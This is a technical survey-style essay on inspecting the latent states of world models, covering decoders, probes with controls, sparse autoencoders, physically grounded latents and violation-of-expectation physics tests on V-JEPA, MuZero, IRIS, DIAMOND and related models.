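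They then decoded two rollouts with the same arm movements, one with the gripper closed and the other with it open. The cup moved with the closed gripper and stayed in place with the open one. This is better evidence than a single convincing video, because identical latents would have produced identical pictures, so the difference must come from the latents. But it may not come from the part that represents the cup. Closed grippers in robot videos often hold something, so the decoder could have learned to draw an object in any closed gripper. The test also covers only one scene, and much broader tests are needed to find out what V-JEPA models have learned about physics.

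Decoding is especially useful for subgoals, which may exist only as latents. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second, slower world model on top of V-JEPA 2-AC. The slower model predicts an intermediate latent, and the ordinary planner then searches for actions that reach it. Given only a picture of the final goal, the two-level version picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 70% of trials, while V-JEPA 2-AC alone never succeeded. The planner doesn't use pictures of the subgoals and no camera recorded them, so the only way to look at them is through a decoder trained on frozen V-JEPA 2 features.

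In the same work, the sharpness of a subgoal's picture was a poor guide to the subgoal's value. The slower model describes a stretch of movement with a short list of numbers, and shorter lists gave blurrier pictures. The blurry pictures often still showed whether the gripper touched the object and which way it was moving, which was enough for planning. Lists of four numbers worked best. With longer lists, the planner tended to choose subgoals that were harder for the robot to reach.

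*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) decodes subgoals that its model derives from written instructions such as "Close the drawer". The paper also trains decoders for rival models to check whether their latents hold enough information about the scene. For LeWorldModel, the reconstructions grew steadily more accurate as the decoder trained. Yet its planner reached the goal in only 20% of the shortest trials in a two-room maze and in none of the longer ones, so a latent can evidently represent the current scene well and still be of little use for planning.

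Those training sequences also show how much a picture depends on the decoder. The latents were frozen, so the pictures improved only because the decoder did. Someone who stopped training the decoder early would have blamed the world model for the poor pictures.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) returned to a diffusion decoder. Their world model, whose largest version has 8 billion parameters, predicts the features of a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. The decoder generates compressed video, using the features at each image position to guide generation there. They trained the decoder only on encoded real frames and use it only for visualisation.

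This decoder has to fill in part of the video itself. In a typical setting, the world model predicts five latents per second and the decoder produces 20 frames per second, so three out of every four frames have no latent of their own. Zholus and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as an advantage because it makes the video smooth. However, an event that falls entirely within the 200 milliseconds between two latents, such as a gripper briefly losing its hold, may come from the decoder alone and not from the world model.

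The decoder is more trustworthy for comparing models than for showing every detail of a single frame. Zholus and colleagues decoded rollouts from predictors with 0.3, 2 and 8 billion parameters, using the same encoder and decoder. The larger predictors followed the real motion more closely, kept objects recognisable and kept two camera views consistent. Contact between gripper and object, and the folding of soft materials, appeared only with the larger predictors. Since only the predictor changed, it is the most likely cause of these differences.

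### Blur and invention

Plain and generative decoders treat missing information in opposite ways. For a given latent $z$, a well-trained plain decoder approximates the average of all the images that could have produced it, for the same reason that two possible balls became two half-bright ones:

$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z].$$

A generative decoder instead draws one image at random from the distribution $p(x \mid z)$.

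Suppose a small bright block can be in any of ten separate places on a black table, with equal probability, and the latent contains nothing about its position. The plain decoder draws ten blocks at a tenth of full brightness, which a viewer could easily take for an empty table. The generative decoder draws one block at full brightness, in the wrong place nine times out of ten. If the block covers 12 pixel values, as the ball in the earlier example did, the expected squared error is

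$$12\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10}\right) = 10.8 \ \text{ for the average,} \qquad 24\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10}\right) = 21.6 \ \text{ for the sample.}$$

The factor of two holds in general for an ideal decoder of each kind. The generative picture looks more realistic but is, on average, further from the truth. The blurry picture does not show the block in a wrong position, but its blur is ambiguous because a decoder with too little capacity also produces blur.

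A plain decoder can also mislead, as it did with LeWAM, a world action model with no decoder of its own. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) introduced LeWAM in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*. They added distractors, objects that move but don't affect the task, to its training scenes, and later trained a plain convolutional decoder on the frozen model. The decoder received three frames of context and then five imagined ones.

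In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the decoded pictures showed the block in the right place but blurred its rotation. The blur affected the context frames as well as the imagined ones, so prediction cannot be the only cause. The distractors in this task, a dot moving along a curve and a sliding bar, almost completely disappeared. In another task, where a robot arm lifts an object, the decoder sometimes left out the distractors, two grey boxes, and sometimes drew them in the wrong place.

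Hegde and colleagues believe that the decoder hallucinated the misplaced boxes, and their probes support this. A linear probe for the boxes' positions in LeWAM scored 0.00 on held-out data from the lifting task, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same probe scored 0.81 on a Dreamer model trained on the same scenes. The evidence isn't conclusive. The LeWAM probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.16 with the true positions, so LeWAM may encode a little information about them, and a convolutional decoder can use patterns that a linear probe misses.

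The averaging formula probably explains both results. The dot travels across the picture, so its average is a faint smear. The boxes only wobble, so their average may still look like a solid box, slightly out of place. A plain decoder can therefore draw a definite object even when the latent contains almost no information about it.

### Telling the latent's content from the decoder's

Four tests can determine whether a block's position in a decoded picture came from the latent or the decoder.

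| Test | If the latent holds the position | If the decoder supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Draw several pictures from one latent | The block stays in place | The block moves (generative decoders only) |
| Decode an uninformative latent | The block vanishes or blurs | The block appears anyway |
| Train a second, different decoder | Both draw the block in the same place | The pictures may disagree |
| Encode the picture again | The new latent matches the old one | The new latent may match as well |

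Repeated sampling is quick and gives clear results when the decoder has many options. If an object could be in any of ten equally likely places, five samples would all agree by chance once in 10,000 times. But agreement alone does not prove that the latent holds the information. If every training image contains the same grey table, the decoder will draw that table whatever latent it receives.

An inspector can address this problem by feeding the decoder an uninformative latent, such as the average of all training latents or one from an unrelated scene, and seeing what it still draws. If LeWAM's decoder were supplying the grey boxes, they should appear in much the same place each time. Bordes and colleagues ran a related comparison, drawing pictures from the representations of both a trained network and a randomly initialised one. This is a less complete control than a constant latent, because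 even an untrained network passes on some information about its input.

*JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (2026) shows why it is worth running more than one test. Its model searches for good settings of an unknown function, and a decoder turns its latents into settings to try. When the paper replaced the decoder with ten random ones, the scores averaged 419.8 and varied by only 26.7 between decoders, compared with 178.2 between repeated runs of the same decoder. The choice of decoder therefore made little difference, but as the paper notes, this doesn't show whether the latent's content matters. In another experiment, a decoder that received the same fixed latent every time scored about as well as the full model, though a second protocol gave a conflicting result.

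Two image decoders trained on the same videos learn the same averages, so both could draw LeWAM's boxes in the same wrong place. Comparing a plain decoder with a generative one should reveal more. Where the generative picture is sharp and the plain one is blurred, the detail is probably not in the latent.

A second decoder also helps compare two world models fairly. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) decoded rollouts from an autoencoder and from a JEPA. The autoencoder's pictures contained far more visual detail, but in some examples the JEPA followed the true motion more accurately. However, the autoencoder's decoder was trained together with its encoder, while the JEPA's was trained afterwards, a confound the paper acknowledges. Training a new decoder on each frozen encoder would remove this confound.

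Re-encoding catches a decoder that ignores or contradicts the latent, which was the purpose of the nearest-neighbour check on RCDM, but it misses details the decoder invents about things the encoder left out. For example, if an encoder gives nearly the same latent wherever the grey boxes are, a picture with the boxes in the wrong place will produce nearly the right latent and pass the test.

### MuZero, whose states need not match any picture

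MuZero presents a harder problem. It turns an observation $o_t$ into a hidden state and then imagines the effect of each action:

$$s_0 = h(o_t), \qquad (r_{k+1}, s_{k+1}) = g(s_k, a_{t+k}), \qquad (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k).$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward, $v$ the predicted value, and $p$ the probabilities for the next move. Training compares only these three outputs with their targets. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent, because it only has to get the consequences for reward right. Two scenes that differ only in the colour of a wall can share one hidden state, and no decoder could then recover the colour.

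The main justification for post-hoc decoding also doesn't hold for MuZero. Unlike joint-embedding training, MuZero's standard training never compares the predicted state $s_k$ with the encoded observation $h(o_{t+k})$, so the two can differ greatly and still produce the same reward and value predictions. A decoder trained on encoded observations may therefore work for $s_0$ and fail on every later state.

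*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted the hidden states themselves instead of turning them into pictures. One example is *MountainCar*, a task in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The states all lay in one small region of the space before training, but afterwards they were spread out, with states of similar value close together. States a few moves apart were also close together. In *MountainCar* these are mostly the same states, because there is one starting region and one goal, so the plot cannot show whether the states were organised by value or by how quickly the car can get from one to another.

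*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) changed MuZero's training to produce pictures of its predictions. It added a decoder to the network and a consistency loss that aligns the predicted hidden states with the encodings of later observations. It trained five such models, on 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. It gave the decoder's loss 25 times as much weight for the Atari games as for the board games, because Atari screens are more complex. The decoded states were more accurate for the board games than for the Atari games, and they became less accurate as the model looked further ahead.

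These pictures come from a modified MuZero. Its decoder loss trains the hidden states to preserve the image, and its consistency loss trains imagined states to resemble those encoded from real observations, which post-hoc decoding needs. An ordinary MuZero may therefore retain less of the scene. The study also trained a version without a decoder for each game, which allows a comparison of how well the two play, but equally good play would not show that their hidden states contain the same information. In an ordinary MuZero, one can still read the predicted reward, value and move probabilities at every imagined state, because training gives those outputs a fixed meaning.

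## What facts can be read out of an agent's latent state?

When Maes and colleagues decoded LeWorldModel's rollouts of a robot arm moving a cube, the pictures kept the overall scene but lost fine details such as the angle of the gripper. The pictures alone cannot settle whether the latent state had lost the angle or the decoder had failed to draw it. A probe tests this directly, because it turns a latent state into a number with a known meaning:

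1. Run the agent, save its latent states $z_i$, and record the true value $y_i$ of the quantity of interest for each one. In a simulator these labels cost almost nothing.
2. Freeze the world model and divide the labelled states into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a small model on the training set to predict $y_i$ from $z_i$.
4. Measure its error on the held-out set.

The small model is usually linear, which means that it outputs a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent. Ridge regression, a common choice, picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

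$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top z_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where the $\alpha$ term penalises large weights and so makes it harder for the probe to fit noise. The alternative is a nonlinear probe, usually a neural network with one or two hidden layers. For yes-or-no facts the score is the accuracy on held-out states. For numbers it is usually

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

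where $\bar y$ is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that gets a negative score.

Suppose a latent state has two numbers, and training on labelled states gives the probe $\hat y = 10z_1 + 5z_2 + 20$ for the position of a block in centimetres. Four held-out states might look like this:

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Predicted position | True position | Error |
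|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 19 | 20 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 28 | 30 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 41 | 40 | 1 |

The squared errors sum to 10, and the squared distances of the true positions from their mean of 25 sum to 500, so $R^2 = 1 - 10/500 = 0.98$. The probe's combination of $z_1$ and $z_2$ tracks the position, though neither variable is itself the position.

### Controls

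A high score does not prove that the world model learned anything about the block. Researchers compare it with three baselines:

- Shuffled labels break the link between states and positions. A probe with enough weights can fit even random labels during training, but on held-out states it should do no better than guessing the average.
- An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, shows how much of the position gets through without any learning.
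- Raw pixels, given to the same kind of probe, show whether the position was already easy to read from the image.

How the researcher splits the data also matters, because successive frames are nearly identical and a probe can do well on a held-out frame by memorising the one before it. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) avoids this by keeping all the frames of an episode on the same side of the split. It also trains one shuffled-label control for each quantity and expresses every model's error as a percentage of the control's. In the example, always guessing the average of 25 cm gives a root-mean-square error of 11.2 cm and the probe's error is 1.6 cm, so the probe would score about 14% against a control that guesses the average. The paper also reports errors in physical units, which $R^2$ alone does not show. An $R^2$ of 0.98 means an error of 1.6 cm here, but it would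 mean 16 m if the positions were spread over hundreds of metres.

### Information the agent may not use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present. Suppose a third number in the latent records a wall's colour, and the policy gives that number a weight of zero. A probe could read the colour perfectly, yet repainting the wall would never change an action. Dreamer's states probably hold many such details, because its decoder needs them to rebuild the image even if the actor doesn't use them.

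*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) looks for this mismatch in PokeWorld, a simulated environment with hidden physical parameters that change between episodes. For each frozen model, it tests whether a linear probe can read a parameter from the latent state and whether the model's forecasts depend on that parameter. Linear probes could read some parameters that didn't affect the forecasts, and failed to read others that did. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a parameter. To find out whether an agent uses a fact, an inspector has to change the latent state and measure the effect.

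### IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND on *Breakout* and *Pong*, using 10,000 frames per game and labels from the Atari console's memory. Zhang trained a ridge probe and a small neural network on every layer and scored them by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the frames takes a turn as the held-out set. These are the $R^2$ values for *Breakout*, taken from the best layer of each model:

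| Input and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

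The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score reveal little about the world models, because a linear probe can read both just as well from raw pixels. Each stays in its own strip of the screen, which makes it easy to find.

The ball is more informative. The probe could not extract its position from raw pixels, although they must contain it, so both models have made it more accessible. An $R^2$ of 0.85 still leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of the position's standard deviation, and 0.58 leaves 65%. An inspector could tell roughly which side of the screen the ball is on, but often not how close it is to the paddle.

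The control scores far below zero mean that the probes overfitted, learning patterns in the training frames that didn't hold in the others. A probe should be able to read something as simple as the paddle even from an untrained network, so the paddle's score of −1.14 suggests that this baseline is too low. Zhang also doesn't report whether neighbouring frames stayed in the same fold.

In *Pong*, linear probes for the ball scored 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND, and nonlinear probes scored 0.995 and 0.99. Zhang attributes the better results in *Pong* to its simpler scene, which has no bricks. *Drama*'s pictures fit this explanation, since they often lacked the ball in *Breakout* but not in *Pong*.

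Nonlinear probes increased R² by at most 0.06 for IRIS and 0.10 for DIAMOND in *Breakout*, and by at most 0.03 for either model in *Pong*. Zhang concludes from this that the models represent the game in an approximately linear way. But small gains near the top of the scale can still matter. For IRIS, the increase from 0.97 to 0.995 cuts the unexplained variance from 3% to 0.5%.

The conclusion also depends on which layer is probed. DIAMOND's network compresses the image to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then expands it. At the bottleneck, a linear probe recovered the ball's horizontal position almost as well as a nonlinear one. In a later layer, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the nonlinear one 0.91, so someone who tried only a linear probe there would have concluded that the position was missing. In IRIS the score hardly changed, from 0.83 in the autoencoder that turns frames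 into tokens to 0.85 in the transformer that predicts the future. The probes therefore mostly measured how IRIS encodes the current frame. As Zhang acknowledges, probes of single frames can miss what the transformer represents about motion.

The choice of probe can reverse a comparison between joint-embedding models. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) changes LeWorldModel's training so that the model predicts the effects of whole sequences of actions. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, a linear probe recovered the block's angle more accurately from the original model, but a nonlinear probe recovered it much more accurately from the new one.

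### Probing imagined states

All of these probes read states encoded from real frames. To learn what an agent expects, an inspector has to probe its predicted states. As with decoders, training the probe on encoded states is safer, because a probe trained on predicted states can hide the model's errors.

*See What I Need, Dream What I Want* nevertheless trains its readouts of free space, depth and object layout on its navigation model's predictions for 0.4 seconds ahead. The comparisons below, on 1,000 test observations, help explain where the information in those predictions comes from. The model's encoding of the real future frame indicates how much information a perfect prediction would contain.

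| What the readout receives | Occupancy overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best pretrained encoder, real future | 29.79% | 0.103 |
| Predicted latent, trained without a prediction loss | 31.37% | 0.107 |
| Predicted latent, full model | 34.81% | 0.091 |
| The model's own encoding of the real future | 35.95% | 0.075 |

The predicted latent comes close to this limit for occupancy and less close for depth. Most of its occupancy score doesn't depend on learning to predict, since latents trained without the prediction loss already reached 31.37%. A room changes little in 0.4 seconds, so a good description of the present also describes the near future fairly well. The advantage over the pretrained encoders is smaller than it looks, because the readouts received each encoder's features averaged into a single vector, which discards much of the layout. The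 best evidence of prediction is the gain of 3.4 percentage points from adding the prediction loss.

Probe readings from longer rollouts need more caution. *Biased Dreams* (2026) found that, across a range of simulated control tasks, the imagined trajectories of Dreamer-type models drifted towards attractors, regions of the latent space that draw in nearby trajectories. The drift occurred with both continuous and discrete latent states. A probe applied to a state near an attractor might give an ordinary speed or posture even if the real robot would be doing something else by then. Applying the same probe to the encoding of the real future frame would expose the difference.

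### Facts that nobody labelled

A probe can find only facts that someone has labeled. Zhang's labels for *Breakout* omit the ball's speed and the remaining bricks, so the study cannot show whether IRIS or DIAMOND represents them. In a simulator, more labels could fix this, but nobody will train a probe for a cue that only the model has picked up on. Unsupervised methods instead try to find the parts of a latent state first and interpret them afterwards.

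One method assigns each latent to one of a small set of symbols. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) ran a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder on 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching, producing 1,568 vectors per video. Liu then trained a quantiser to assign each vector to the nearest of eight learned reference points, which served as the symbols, and labelled each video with its most common symbol.

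The same symbol dominated in all five categories. The symbols carried 0.036 bits of information about whether a video showed archery or bowling, and 0.117 bits about whether it showed archery or marching. Perfectly distinguishing two equally common categories takes 1 bit. Liu reports very small p-values, but acknowledges that the tests treated vectors from the same video as independent. All the archery videos received the dominant symbol, as did about nine in ten of the bowling videos and seven in ten of the marching ones. With ten videos of each kind, the largest difference is only three marching videos. If three of twenty videos differ from the rest, all three will fall into the same category by chance about 21% of the time. Liu reads the shared symbol as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions in a compact common space, but a set of only eight symbols may be too coarse to tell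 the actions apart. These results are so far little evidence of a readable vocabulary in V-JEPA 2.

Sparse autoencoders offer a much larger vocabulary. As the primer in *Position* (2025) explains, such a network may have more features than its input has numbers, but only a few can be active at once. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which applies the method to world action models, computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde z,\ k)\big), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}\, f ,$$

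where $\tilde z$ is a normalised latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any that are negative. Training makes $\hat z$ match $\tilde z$ and needs no labels. An inspector can then look at the frames that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies autoencoders to three frozen driving models. The standard autoencoder has 4,096 features and uses 64 at each image position. The paper compares it with a new design that groups features into blocks of four that switch on together, and lets each block affect neighbouring positions. The blocks are meant to capture concepts such as "car" that may vary in several ways at once, which a single feature cannot do.

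To test whether the features matched familiar things, Tao and colleagues used automatically labelled road scenes. They picked the feature or block that best located each of four things (cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights) and tested it on 66 other images. They scored the results by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The standard features averaged 0.24 and the blocks 0.35. The blocks scored 0.67 for roads, so their average for the other three was only about 0.24.

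The blocks also recovered more of the original activations, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 against 0.68, but they could use up to 256 numbers per position, compared with 64. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features. Another autoencoder in the comparison recovered slightly less of the activations than the standard one, yet its features scored 0.34 for locating the same four things.

Labels are hard to avoid even here, because Tao and colleagues needed them to find out what the features meant. A feature that matches none of the four concepts could be meaningless, or it could be the kind of unknown cue an inspector hopes to discover. The F1 score can't be used to determine which.

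*LpWM* (2026) builds sparsity into the world model, a JEPA whose latents contain no negative numbers and many zeros. The set of nonzero entries indicated the motion's regime (a phase with its own rules), and the sizes of those entries tracked the continuous state within that regime.

### Training latents to match physical quantities

*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should give latents a physical meaning from the start. One of its principles is to train on whatever supervision is available, from exact measurements to rough ranges.

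Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, built such a model for settings where sensors give only approximate readings. In one version, the latent has a physical part $z_p$, with one entry per quantity, and a visual part $z_v$ for everything else in the image. The training loss includes the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interp}} = \lVert z_p - \hat\mu \rVert_2^2 ,$$

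where $\hat\mu$ is the average of 50 samples from a rough estimate of the true state. Mao and colleagues created these estimates by adding noise to simulator states. If a position can range over 10 m and the noise level is 5%, the centre of the estimate can be up to 25 cm off in either direction. These errors average out over many examples because they are centred on the truth. A real sensor that always reads 25 cm too far would teach the latent the same mistake.

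Known equations of motion then advance the physical state, and training only has to find their unknown parameters, such as the mass of a pole. Every step of an imagined rollout can therefore be read without a probe. Mao and colleagues tested the design on balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving a small robot car. Its predictions over 30 steps were more accurate than those of purely data-driven models. It also recovered the true parameters of the first two systems with low error, but the car's true parameters were not known for comparison.

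This approach has several limitations. Someone must know the form of the equations, and Mao and colleagues expect accuracy to fall if the equations leave out an important effect such as tyre slip. Training needs an estimate of the state at every time step and takes two or three stages, with the parts trained in earlier stages kept frozen. The three test systems are also much simpler than a busy street.

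*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) keeps the learned dynamics and only adds a physical target to a JEPA's training. With this target, probes recovered most quantities more accurately. In a two-room maze, however, a nonlinear probe recovered position more accurately but a linear probe did so less accurately, so the target had added information about position but made it harder to decode linearly.

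Labels may not be necessary if the agent's actions are varied enough. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, point out that a model can predict accurately with latents that mix several state variables. They prove that, under certain conditions, a JEPA-type objective separates $d$ variables if at least $2d+1$ actions affect them in sufficiently different ways (nine actions for four variables). One condition is that each image fully determines the state, which fails whenever one object hides another. Even when the theorem applies, the variables come out in an arbitrary order and on arbitrary scales, so a person still has to work out which latent corresponds to which variable.

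Physical training also leaves part of the latent unexplained. In Mao and colleagues' model, the visual part, $z_v$, captures whatever the equations omit, including other moving objects. If the equations omit pedestrians, any trace of one would be in $z_v$, where no entry has an assigned meaning.

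## What do joint-embedding video models know about objects and physics?

A robot that plans with V-JEPA 2's features needs them to reflect some basic physics, such as the fact that a cup still exists when the arm hides it and that a block can't pass through a table. A probe can test for a position or an angle, but it is less clear which number would represent a hidden cup's continued existence. Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with infants, who can't answer questions about what they expect. In a method called violation of expectation, psychologists show an infant two nearly identical scenes, one physically impossible, and measure which one the infant looks at longer. Researchers now apply this method to video models, measuring prediction error instead of looking time.

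### How the test works

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. In one video it comes out on the other side, and in the other it never reappears. Everything else is the same. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on pairs like this:

1. The encoder $f$ reads the first $C$ frames of a short window.
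2. The predictor $p$ predicts the representation of the next $M$ frames.
3. A second encoder $g$ encodes the frames that actually followed. The distance between prediction and outcome is the "surprise" at that moment:

$$S_t = \lVert p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1 .$$

4. The window moves forward two frames at a time, and the surprise values are averaged over the video. V-JEPA passes if the impossible video has the higher average.

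Guessing gives 50%. The test needs no extra training, and the only label it needs is which video is impossible.

Comparing each impossible video with a matched possible one makes the test much easier because it cancels out the effect of the rest of the scene. On videos about object permanence (the principle that objects don't appear from nowhere or vanish), the average surprise was 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. The standard deviation within each group was 0.012 to 0.016, so surprise often differed more between two unrelated possible videos than the violation added.

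Garrido and colleagues also scored videos one at a time, using the highest surprise in each video instead of the average. The error rate here is the chance that a random possible video scores higher than a random impossible one. Depending on the principle, it was 19% to 30% for the largest V-JEPA and 24% to 38% for people. On matched pairs, V-JEPA's error rate was below 0.3%, compared with 12.5% to 30% for people. The single-video results are more relevant to robots, because a robot sees a single stream of events and has no matching video to compare it with.

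### Scores on four benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues used three collections of videos. IntPhys uses simulated scenes to test object permanence, shape constancy and continuity of movement. GRASP, also simulated, covers ten properties, including gravity, support and collision. InfLevel uses real footage, and two of its three tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time, so it can't use that clip.

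V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did the language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although they were tested differently. They produce text and have no comparable prediction error, so Garrido and colleagues asked them which video was impossible.

Accuracy varies widely between principles, which the averages don't show. A smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on GRASP's support test, compared with 58% for untrained networks. For colour constancy, solidity and collision, V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the low frame rate, or the rarity of such interactions in the training videos, may explain this. They also chose the context length that gave the best score for each property, so the GRASP and InfLevel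 results are best cases. Using a single fixed length lowered V-JEPA's scores slightly.

Later results complicate the comparison with generative models. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking JEPA*, collected scores from several evaluations and added their own:

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, Large | learned features | 92.2% | 67.0% | 58.9% |
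| V-JEPA, Huge | learned features | 89.4% | 73.0% | 59.9% |
| V-JEPA 2, Huge | learned features | 87.2% | not given | not given |
| V-JEPA 2, Large, retrained on less video | learned features | 96.9% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, Huge, retrained on less video | learned features | 88.5% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixels | 59.4% | 61.3% | 54.4% |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | compressed image codes | 99.5% | 60.1% | 44.8% |

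Cosmos, a video generator that predicts codes a decoder can turn back into images, has the highest IntPhys score in the table, so joint-embedding training is not the only way to do well on this benchmark. But Cosmos scores below chance on InfLevel, so a near-perfect score on one benchmark is little evidence of how a model will do on another. V-JEPA 2 scores lower on IntPhys than the original V-JEPA, and the Huge models score lower than the Large ones. Differences of a few points on IntPhys are therefore a weak reason to prefer one model.

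The fourth benchmark, IntPhys 2, has more complex scenes, with changing shadows, natural obstructions and moving cameras. It tests permanence, immutability (objects keep their properties), continuity and solidity. *IntPhys 2* reports that most models performed at chance, while people were nearly perfect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 52% for V-JEPA 2 and 96% for people.

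### Other causes of prediction error

A high prediction error may come from an impossible event or from anything else that is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated the two with simulated videos of a falling ball. Below the ball is either a solid platform or a gap, and the ball either stops at platform height or keeps falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the gap, and the reverse is true of falling. If V-JEPA 2's error tracked physics, the higher error would switch from one movement to the other when the platform disappeared. It did not:

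| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Gap | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

The two videos in each row share the same opening frames, so V-JEPA 2 makes the same prediction for both. In both rows, its prediction was closer to the falling ball. This may be because the platform made no difference to the prediction, or because a ball resting in view is harder to match than one that has dropped below the platform. Either way, a benchmark that used only the gap would have given V-JEPA 2 a good score for the wrong reason.

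Hristov and colleagues also tested the error as an alarm for impossible events, using one threshold for all videos, which they set on separate scenes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of impossible and possible clips classified correctly, was 53.9%. The alarm wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, which implies that it flagged about 77% of the impossible ones. An impossible clip was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to be flagged as a possible one, so an alarm is weak evidence of an impossible event.

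Even when a pair gets the right verdict, the error may come from the wrong part of the video. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the place and time at which each violation became visible and measured the error there. They trained a V-JEPA on videos from cameras worn by young children and tested an early version of it on 150 pairs:

| | Correct at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
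|---|---|---|
| Correct over the whole video | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole video | 24 | 60 |

The whole-video score and the score at the violation disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). Of the 66 pairs that the whole-video score got right, 19 were right because of error elsewhere in the scene. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since this version of V-JEPA was no better than chance overall. But the two scores can also differ when the whole-video score is high. Another V-JEPA trained on children's videos scored about 80% for continuity over whole videos but 54% at the violations. A much larger V-JEPA scored about 68% over whole videos and 73% at the violations.

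Unlike these V-JEPA models, which only predict what happens in video, LeWorldModel also plans actions. It has passed a similar test. Maes and colleagues moved objects to random places during simulated episodes, and the prediction error rose in all three environments. Hristov and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's error also rises when a real outcome is paired with the wrong action, so its predictions do depend on the action. However, a change of colour raised the error too. In DINO-WM, another planning model, recolouring an object raised the error about 16 times as much as reversing the action did, even though both changes altered the pixels by a similar amount. The size of an error spike in such a model therefore doesn't show whether a block has teleported or the lighting has changed.

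### A change one third of the way through the encoder

Prediction error depends on both the encoder and the predictor. To study the encoder alone, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAEv2. One probe classified IntPhys videos as possible or impossible. Its accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, jumped to about 85% to 95% about a third of the way through the encoder, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The jump came at about the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, and whether the videos tested object permanence, shape or continuity.

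Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. To find out what changes there, they simulated a single ball rolling in eight directions at seven speeds from seven starting points, for a total of 392 videos. Probes could decode the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction reliably only from the zone onwards.

Experiments on individual image patches help explain the delay. Early layers already hold traces of direction, but each is tied to one place in the frame. By the end of the zone, the encoder has turned these local signals into one that is available across the image. A single patch is then often enough to read the direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also works on the other half.

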